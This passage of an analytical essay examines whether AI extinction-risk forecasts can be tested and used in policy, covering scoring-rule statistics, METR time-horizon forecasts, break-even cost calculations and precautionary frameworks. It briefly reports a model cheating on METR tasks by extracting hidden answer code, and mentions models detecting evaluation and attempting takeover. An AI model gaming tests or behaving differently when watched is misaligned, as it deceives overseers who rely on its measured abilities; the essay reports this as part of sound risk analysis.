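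They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probabilities of the events they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that she never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor say the two would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions before F had a 95% chance of being ahead on the logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion on the Brier score.

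These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. Even a perfect forecaster does worse on harder questions, with an expected logarithmic score of −0.69 on an event with a 50% chance and −0.06 on one with a 1% chance. If G happens to get slightly easier questions, G will outscore F despite her bad habit.

The number of questions needed is roughly

N = z² × (variance of the difference in scores) / (average difference in scores)²

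where z is 1.645 for a 95% chance. Let ε be the lowest probability that G will report, here 0.01. F has an advantage only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below ε. Averaged over all the questions, that advantage is about ε²/4, or 0.000025. A single score typically varies by about 0.5, which is 20,000 times as much. With different questions for each forecaster, the formula gives 8z²/ε⁴, or about 2 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure is lower because they wanted only the order of magnitude and left out the constants.

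Now suppose F and G answer the *same* questions, as competitors in a tournament normally do. Their scores are identical on every event with a true probability of at least 1%, so those questions cancel out of the difference between their scores. *Comparing sequential forecasters*, which compares baseball and weather forecasters, also bases its statistical method on the variance of the differences between scores.

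Take an event with a true probability of 0.5%, so that F says 0.5% and G says 1%. If it doesn't happen, F does better by about 0.005. If it does, F does worse by 0.69. On average F gains 0.0015. Over all true probabilities from 0 to ε, both the average gain and its variance are about ε/4, so the formula gives

N = z² × (ε/4) / (ε/4)² = 4z²/ε

This is about 1,080 questions if every question is about an event with a probability below 1%. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one question in a hundred matters, so F and G need a hundred times as many, 4z²/ε² or about 108,000. The same calculation for the Brier score gives 3z²/ε in the first case and 3z²/ε² in the second.

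| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster, spread from 0 to 1 | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| Shared, spread from 0 to 1 | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Shared, all below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The last row's figure of 1,080 questions is slightly too low. Only about five of those events would happen, and the formula is rough when the result depends on so few. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives F a 93% chance of being ahead after 1,080 questions, and he needs nearly 1,400 for 95%. That is still about a million times fewer than he would need with different questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that such a habit is "simply empirically undetectable" is too strong.

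A large exaggeration is even easier to detect, and doesn't require a second forecaster. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If her figures were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Reaching the same 5% would take about 100 events at 3%, the probability the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction, and nearly 800 at the superforecasters' 0.38%.

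### Where the questions would come from

Nobody has 300 independent events that resemble extinction from AI, or even ten. There is only one human species, and the ways AI might destroy it share causes. If researchers find a reliable way to control advanced systems, most of those dangers will shrink together.

If the differences in score have a correlation of even 0.01 with one another, the formula given earlier for averaging estimates implies that an unlimited number of questions would give no more information than 100 independent ones. F and G could therefore never reach the equivalent of 1,080 independent questions.

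Forecasters could be tested on other kinds of rare events, such as bank failures, dam collapses or coups in stable countries. AI systems have made such questions much easier to produce. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI systems to write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025 and to find the answers afterwards. But the questions were mostly about ordinary news, and only a small fraction had forecasts below 2% or above 98%.

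Mistakes in the answers also matter more when events are rare. An expert who checked 100 of the questions found that the system had wrongly recorded one event as having happened. This hardly affects a forecaster who says 30%. But for events with a true probability of 0.01%, one false "yes" in every hundred answers would make G's forecast of 1% look well calibrated and F's forecast of 0.01% look far too low.

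Tests like this could catch people who say 1% whenever they mean "very unlikely". A forecaster who passed would have shown that she can handle small probabilities in general, but whether she understands AI would remain a matter of judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger argument before the thought experiment, that skill with one kind of event may not extend to a very different kind. Scoring forecasters on more questions about dams can't answer that argument.

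Tetlock and his co-authors had similarly conceded in 2022 that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for the long-run outcome.

### Does the logarithmic score reward high estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the logarithmic score pushes an unsure forecaster towards the top of her range. We can test this by calculating her expected score.

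Suppose she thinks that the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, which gives a mean of 3.7%. Her expected score for reporting a probability q is

0.037 × ln q + 0.963 × ln(1 − q)

| Report | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.257 |
| 1% (the median) | −0.180 |
| 3.7% (the mean) | −0.158 |
| 10% | −0.187 |

The mean scores best, as it must with any proper scoring rule, and the top of her range scores slightly worse than the median. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the lowest figure is the most dangerous to report, but that doesn't make the highest figure the safest.

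In any case, the argument could not explain the XPT's figures for extinction by 2100, because the organizers didn't pay anyone by the logarithmic score on that question.

### AI milestones and their definitions

The nearest available test uses forecasts of AI's progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted past AI milestones well will probably predict future ones well. Molly Hickman goes further in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She thinks that if Metaculus forecasters keep getting the pace of progress right, they probably understand the mechanisms behind it, and that we are beginning to see whether AI resembles the arrival of search engines or that of nuclear weapons. But a good forecast of pace doesn't settle which it resembles, because someone could make one by extending a line on a graph without understanding the mechanism. That method did better than most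 people in the XPT.

Milestones are also hard to define. Metaculus asked whether machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040, and over 1,300 forecasters gave a combined answer of 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant very little, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A politician who read only the headline would have thought forecasters were nearly certain of a much bigger achievement.

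Other questions set conditions that a powerful system might fail for reasons that have little to do with how powerful it is. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is probably the most quoted of them. One trader bet "no" on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because the criteria require a single unified system and involve the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A company could build an AI that replaces most office workers and never have it play the game.

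Metaculus's question about the "first general AI system" has stricter criteria. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies those criteria, the system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges trying to expose the machine can send it text, images and audio. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the question is still too weak, though only seven people had traded.

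Metaculus's median dates have moved back and forth. When the Manifold market on weak AGI opened, the Metaculus median was October 18, 2025, a date that passed without a qualifying system. In February 2025 the median was October 21, 2027. By the end of August it had moved up to April 19, 2027, and on October 30 the question's page showed it back at October 17, 2027. The median for the first general AI system was July 2032 in February 2025 and September 2032 in March 2026, according to a copy saved by Longterm Wiki's *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

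The missed date in 2025 is little evidence of poor forecasting, because a median gives the event only a 50% chance of happening by then. The later changes are also hard to interpret, because the median doesn't show whether forecasters changed their minds about how fast AI was improving or about whether anyone would run the required tests.

The arguments over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how hard it would be to agree that a vaguer milestone had been reached. When OpenAI launched the model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later see the launch as the moment AGI was created. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, but only 62.7% when the testers used their standard software instead of a version with special features for OpenAI's models.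 The organization that runs the test said that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

LEAP's AGI question, like its question about rapid progress, depends on a vote. The answer will be yes if most panelists agree that a commercial system can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026 the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, and expected it in 2050 if it does. The Metaculus dates are one or two decades earlier, but they are for such different events that both groups could be right.

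### LEAP's forecasts of task lengths

A better milestone would be a number that someone measures regularly. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds at about 80% of the tasks that take people three hours.

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP asked its panel for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already exceeded the public's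 year-end forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

The panel seems to have expected progress to slow. METR's well-known chart showed horizons doubling about every four months. At that rate, 1.5 hours in late April would become about 6.4 hours by the end of December. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months. They also thought AI had only an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Starting from the Mythos result, the four-month trend would reach eight hours in about half a year.

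Forecasters again predicted less AI progress than simple extrapolation implied, and the early result was closer to the extrapolation. This time the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts did, whereas in the XPT they expected slower progress. They may have learned from the earlier misses, although LEAP has a different panel.

METR's later work makes it harder to score the forecasts. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how cheating was counted. The model had exploited bugs in the tests, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. A forecast about such a model could be right or wrong depending on whether METR counts a task solved by cheating as a failure.

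When METR published new results in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says progress remained exponential on some abilities, but models were weaker when a task needed judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the weakness didn't surprise him.

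Changing the tasks makes METR's measurements more informative but the forecasts harder to grade. Someone who predicted 3.4 hours in April was forecasting performance on the old tasks, and the same model might have a different time horizon on the new ones.

### Does the milestone measure the right thing?

A forecast can also predict METR's chart correctly and still be wrong about AI's effects. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the chart with data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. From June to October 2026, the length of internal OpenAI tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

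Evidence from Anthropic points the other way. METR studied the company's research in detail and concluded that AI capabilities there had recently been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected this, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Evidently, people who worry about AI risk can underestimate AI progress too.

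Naam used almost no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't released enough, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. So both findings might be correct, but about different companies or different kinds of work. An outsider can't currently tell whether the forecasters who expect the fastest progress are overestimating or underestimating it.

### The questions that resolve in 2030

More of the XPT's questions will have answers in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have distinctive views about existential risk. One of these questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91,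 or about 1.09 to 1.

The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' median. Humanity's survival until then would favour the superforecasters' estimate by a likelihood ratio of about 1.0002 to 1.

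## When a decision depends on the probability

To decide on a particular measure, a government only needs to know whether the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is above or below the level at which the measure is worth its cost. It therefore doesn't always have to choose between the XPT's two median forecasts of that risk, 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters.

### The break-even probability

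Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, calculate the benefit of a security measure by multiplying the probability of a successful attack by the losses it would cause and by the share of the risk that the measure removes. The same formula works for AI:

expected benefit = probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss

Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives the break-even probability:

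break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

If the risk is higher than this, the measure is worth its cost.

When you work backwards like this, a rough estimate of the risk can be enough to make a decision. Mueller and Stewart found that US spending on homeland security rose by over $1 trillion in the decade after the September 11, 2001 attacks. To be worth the money, the extra spending would have to prevent 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year like the attempted Times Square bombing. That is more than four a day, which is implausibly high even without an exact forecast of terrorism.

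Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends break-even analysis to regulators who can't quantify the benefits of a rule. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles. It expected the rule to cost at least $546 million and to bring measurable benefits of $265 million to $396 million. For the rule to break even, other benefits, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own child, had to be worth roughly $200 million. When an agency can't estimate the size of the benefits, Sunstein wants it to state the conditions under which the rule would be justified. A legislature could do the same for an AI law by stating that the law is worth passing if the risk is above, say, 0.5%.

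Two hypothetical policies show when it matters whether the probability of extinction is 0.38% or 3%. Suppose extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, which is 8 billion lives at $1 million each. US agencies value a life at more than $10 million, so this figure is low by American standards, and it leaves out everyone not yet born. A government can pay $100 billion for a safety programme or accept $20 trillion in lost output from a halt to AI development. Either would remove a tenth of the risk up to 2100.

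| | Safety programme | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 billion | $20 trillion |
| Break-even probability | 0.0125% | 2.5% |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 0.38% | $3 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 3% | $24 trillion | $24 trillion |

The programme is worth far more than it costs at either estimate. It would be worth its cost even at 0.12%, the median among the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, so a legislature could fund it without deciding who is right. The halt would lose about $17 trillion if the superforecasters are right and gain about $4 trillion if the experts are, so the decision to impose it depends on whose estimate is right.

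A published example resembles the first case. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* estimates how dangerous biological research would have to be before science did more harm than good. The break-even level is an extra yearly risk of death of 0.16%, equivalent to a catastrophe that kills half of humanity every 320 years. That is about four times the risk implied by the forecasts of the XPT's biological experts and 77 times the risk implied by the superforecasters' forecasts. Science was therefore worth its risks under either group's forecasts, even though they differed widely.

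### How much of the risk a measure removes

In both invented cases, the tenth is also a guess. The break-even probabilities change a great deal if it is wrong:

| Share of the risk removed | Safety programme | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0025% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.0125% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.125% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 1.25% | Never worth its cost |

If the programme removes only a thousandth of the risk, the superforecasters and the experts disagree about that too. A tenfold error in the share of risk removed has the same effect as a tenfold error in p(doom), yet p(doom) gets most of the attention.

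The share matters just as much in Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* His central case has a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. He assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of this risk, and that a year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Under the same assumptions, his equation implies that spending nothing is best if the risk is below about 0.24%. If a year's GDP would achieve only 5% of the maximum reduction, that threshold rises to about 3.2%, and a 1% risk would no longer justify any spending. Nobody has measured how well such spending works, so Jones tries a wide range of values. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most cases, and the exceptions mainly combine a low risk with ineffective spending.

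Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has three steps:

1. Each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the programme saves at least 181,500 American lives on average.
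2. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, that is $646 billion, comfortably more than the cost.

The programme would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, only about a thirtieth of the roughly 1.85% total risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade. They defend their figure of 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine a large number of worlds like ours and accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is a judgement, though a modest-sounding one. Most of the money would go on pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By the same arithmetic, the AI spending would break even if it had about one chance in 65,000 of preventing a catastrophe.

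Estimates of how much a pause in AI development would reduce the risk are even less settled. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a system in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps it. In an example it takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, this system cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The paper describes these figures as judgements used to build a scenario. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) starts from the same two percentages, but assumes that a 12-month pause at the outset produces this drop if computing power stays constant. Under two other sets of assumptions, such a pause lowers the probability by only 4.7 or 2.3 percentage points, and it does not help at all if it begins after about month 13 or month 30.

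A measure can also raise the risk, for instance if a halt in one country lets a less careful country take the lead. Suppose the $20 trillion halt has a 60% chance of removing a third of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a quarter to it. On average it removes a tenth, as in the example above. If the two chances are swapped, it adds slightly to the risk on average, so no probability of extinction could justify it, and a higher p(doom) would make it look worse. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a halt because they have different expectations of how other countries would react.

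### Pascal's wager

The break-even probability falls as the potential loss grows. Suppose we also count 10 quadrillion people who might live in the future if humanity survives, and value each life at $1 million. The halt then breaks even at a probability of one in 50 million, which no forecaster could distinguish from one in 5 billion.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that people should believe in God even if he probably doesn't exist, because the reward for believing would be infinite. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the probability no longer matters. Likewise, someone who treats extinction as infinitely bad will conclude that preventing it should always come first, however unlikely extinction is.

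One old objection to Pascal's wager is that some other god might punish believers. The same problem arises with AI. Halting AI might prevent extinction, but it might also deprive humanity of technology that would save it from another threat. If each possibility has a chance of around one in a billion, and the stakes are vast, the choice between halting AI and racing ahead depends on which guess is slightly larger.

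People who want action on AI usually reply that estimates of several percent aren't tiny. A 3% risk is like playing Russian roulette with one bullet in a 33-chamber revolver, which people would refuse to do without any Pascalian argument. I think this is a good answer for a government that trusts the estimate. It is less convincing for an individual. An official with one chance in 10,000 of getting the safety programme adopted would lower a 3% risk by only about one in three million.

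Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem by leaving future generations out. They say the argument from future generations "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices today, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, for minuscule reductions in risk. Voters would reject this, so a democratic government couldn't use the argument. If only people alive today count, the loss is limited and the probability matters again.

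Narayanan and Kapoor aren't satisfied with this either. They argue that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk carries so much expected harm that governments would have to consider drastic measures, including stopping AI development. That doesn't always follow, since the $20 trillion halt above isn't worth its cost at a 1% risk. Their more basic objection is to how anyone arrived at the 1%, and it would apply just as much if the stakes were small.

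### Limiting expected value

Some philosophers would change the rule of maximizing expected value so that tiny probabilities can't dominate it. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero, reasoning that a healthy man of 56 ignores the same chance of dying within the day. But under such a rule, a group can ignore a large risk if each member contributes only a small part of it. If 20 laboratories each run an experiment with a one in 20,000 chance of killing everyone, each can ignore its own risk, although together they create a risk of about one in 1,000.

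Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every way to avoid betting on tiny chances of enormous gains has implausible consequences. Suppose you have a guaranteed prize and can exchange it for one that is ten times as good but 99.9% as likely. The exchange looks sensible, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 10,000 exchanges, you have about one chance in 22,000 of winning something unimaginably good. To avoid ending up with that gamble, you must either refuse an enormous gain at some point because of a very small loss of probability, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

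In 2011, Holden Karnofsky suggested a less radical correction, which is to treat an estimate of how much good an action will do as evidence and combine it with a prior. Suppose most actions of a certain kind do between −1 and +1 units of good, and someone calculates that a new one will do 100. If the prior and the calculation's error both follow bell curves, the combined estimate is only about 0.01 when the calculation is typically off by 100, but 50 when it is typically off by 1. Very high estimates therefore count for little when they are unreliable. This helps against a proposal that claims to save quadrillions of future lives, but the result depends heavily on the choice of prior.

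### Setting the thresholds first

Aryeh Englander, who challenged Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would increase the risk, has proposed a way to use p(doom) without asking for more precision than anyone has:

1. Work out roughly at which probabilities the decision would change.
2. Collect estimates from experts, models and other sources, and find a plausible range.
3. If the whole range is on the same side of every threshold, stop and decide.
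4. If it isn't, ask whether more research would be worth its cost. If so, split the question into parts, study those that could change the decision, and repeat.

If the safety programme is justified above a probability of 0.0125% and the halt above 2.5%, and plausible estimates run from 0.38% to 3%, a government could approve the programme at once and keep studying the halt. Choosing the thresholds before estimating the probability also makes it harder to pick a number that suits a policy one already likes. Englander admits that the right thresholds are difficult to find, since they depend on how much risk a society will tolerate. Someone must also decide which estimates are plausible, because a range that included every estimate anyone has given would contain almost every threshold.

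### Robust decision-making

Other methods try to do without probabilities for as long as possible. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described the best-known of them, robust decision-making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book from the American research organization RAND. Water agencies in the western United States have used it to plan for droughts. It works roughly as follows:

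1. Officials and analysts list the possible policies, the goals and the things nobody knows.
2. A computer model calculates how each policy would turn out in thousands of possible futures.
3. For each future, the analysts work out each policy's *regret*, meaning how much worse it does than the best policy for that future.
4. They look for what the futures in which a promising policy fails have in common.
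5. They change the policy to protect it against those futures, and run the model again.

The aim is a policy that does acceptably in most futures, even if it is best in few of them. Step 5 is especially useful because it produces new options. For example, a plan for AI might start with inspections and add a halt that begins only if inspectors find certain warning signs.

But likelihood comes back when the analysts decide which futures to include. Suppose the halt would remove half of the risk instead of a tenth, while the safety programme still removes a tenth. This table shows the regret in trillions of dollars:

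| | No risk | 0.38% risk | 3% risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 2.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Safety programme | 0.1 | 0 | 76 | 76 |
| Halt | 20 | 7.7 | 0 | 20 |

A government that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible would choose the halt. If the analysts consider 3% far-fetched and make 1% the highest risk in the model, the largest regret is $20 trillion for both doing nothing and the halt, and about $12 trillion for the programme. The government would then choose the programme, although nobody has assigned a probability to any column.

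When no policy does well in every future, RAND's analysts calculate how likely the futures in which a policy does badly would have to be for another policy to be the better choice. In this example, the break-even probability is about 0.62%. The halt is better than the programme if the risk is above that, and the XPT's two medians are on opposite sides of it.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* develops this idea and recommends resilience, the ability of a society to withstand and recover from harm whatever its cause. Their examples include early warning systems, accident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and help for software developers who use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers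 exploit them. They warn that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would reduce resilience, because a failure at one company could then harm everyone.

The break-even formula shows why such policies are attractive. If a measure has other benefits, these reduce the cost that the lower risk of catastrophe has to cover:

break-even probability = (cost − other benefits) / (share of the risk removed × loss)

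A $100 billion programme that prevents $100 billion of ordinary cybercrime pays for itself even if the probability of catastrophe is zero. Shulman and Thornley make the same point about pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year. That is more than their proposed measures would cost, so a legislator could vote for them without believing that a pandemic could ever kill billions.

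Resilience is the best option where it is available, but it doesn't determine how much to spend once the ordinary benefits run out. It also involves a forecast about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to notice problems and strengthen their defences. If an AI system could instead take control within weeks, accident reports would arrive too late. Someone who relies on resilience alone must therefore think that a sudden takeover is unlikely or that nothing else would help against it.

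### Precaution

Precaution puts more weight on the worst outcome. Under its strict form, nobody may build a dangerous technology until they have shown that it is safe. This rule avoids the need to estimate how likely the danger is, but as Tetlock and his colleagues told Taleb, somebody still has to decide which frightening stories to respond to.

Without probabilities, precautionary reasoning can support opposite policies. Mueller and Stewart quote the security expert Bruce Schneier's example of a country deciding whether to build a nuclear power plant. The plant could melt down, but without it the country could run out of electricity and fall into anarchy. People could likewise invoke precaution for or against a halt to AI.

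Mueller and Stewart also describe how US officials gave likelihood too little weight. The Department of Homeland Security often rated a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack on an 80-point scale, rated the likelihood of an attack on a 20-point scale, and added the two scores. A target with 80 points for consequences and none for likelihood would rank above one with 50 for consequences and 20 for likelihood, so the department could spend money protecting a place that nobody would attack.

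The milder version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is easier to defend. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental harm. This rules out waiting for proof before acting, which seems right for AI as well. But nobody can tell whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of how likely the damage is.

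### Commitments tied to capabilities

AI companies have mostly preferred instead to promise that they will act when a system reaches a certain level of ability. A company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. It then designs tests for that ability and decides in advance which safeguards it will require. If the tests show that a model has the ability, the company either adds the safeguards before releasing the model or does not release it.

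People can observe the trigger, which is an advantage over p(doom). A sceptic who thinks no model will ever be able to help make a weapon can accept the promise because she expects never to have to act on it. Someone who expects such a model next year can accept it too. They don't have to agree on a probability before a test result arrives, and the result may make one unnecessary.

To set the level, the company has to judge how much help makes a disaster too likely, since almost any model gives some help to someone. It also has to allow for mistakes in the tests. Suppose one new model in ten has the dangerous ability, and the tests detect it 80% of the time but raise a false alarm for 5% of harmless models. A model that the tests clear still has about a 2.3% chance of being dangerous. Whether that chance is acceptable depends on how much harm the model could do. The chance could be much higher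 if the model can tell when people are testing it.

A company can also rewrite a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Tests work better for some dangers than for others. Researchers can ask biologists to check a model's laboratory instructions, but they can't easily test whether a future system would try to take control once it was powerful enough to succeed.

### What governments and developers have done

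In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and misuse than it had given any earlier model. After testing the model, Anthropic could no longer rule out that it would substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company said it had not established that the model could do this, and took the step as a precaution. OpenAI gave a similar reason in July 2025, when it applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies acted on test results and a judgement about how much doubt was acceptable, and neither cited a probability of human extinction.

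The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, gives probability a more formal role. Companies that sign it must assess four kinds of large-scale risk, including loss of control of an AI system, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They must also define levels of risk by what a model can do, and say which safeguards each level requires. They may express their estimates of harm in words such as "unlikely", in percentages, or in some other suitable form. A company can therefore comply by using the vague words that Scott Alexander complained about, without publishing a p(doom).

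The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes experts' disagreement about whether people could lose control of AI and doesn't settle on a probability. It presents policymakers with an "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, and if they wait for proof, they may be too late. A break-even calculation would help because it shows how strong the evidence has to be for each measure. Compulsory accident reports, for example, can be justified with far weaker evidence than a halt.

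Governments have also begun to restrict individual models. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose LEAP survey had closed two days earlier. In that survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the *initial* public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The US order didn't count because both models had already been released.

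Forecasters who predicted an early government restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold a Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI had reached a dangerous level of ability, and to new EU powers that would take effect in August 2026. Those who predicted a later one thought that companies' restraint would make government action less necessary, or that governments would regulate how people use AI rather than its release.

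The system in the AI Futures Project's example would differ from all this because a probability of catastrophe would itself decide whether a company could continue. Regulators already use calculated risks for nuclear power plants, but those calculations rely on decades of records of how often pumps and valves fail. Assessors of an AI company would have no comparable records. If one assessor thought like the XPT's median superforecaster and another like its median AI expert, whether a project met a 1% cap would depend on which of them assessed it. The government would have to choose the assessors before it knew their answers, or companies would look for the most lenient ones.
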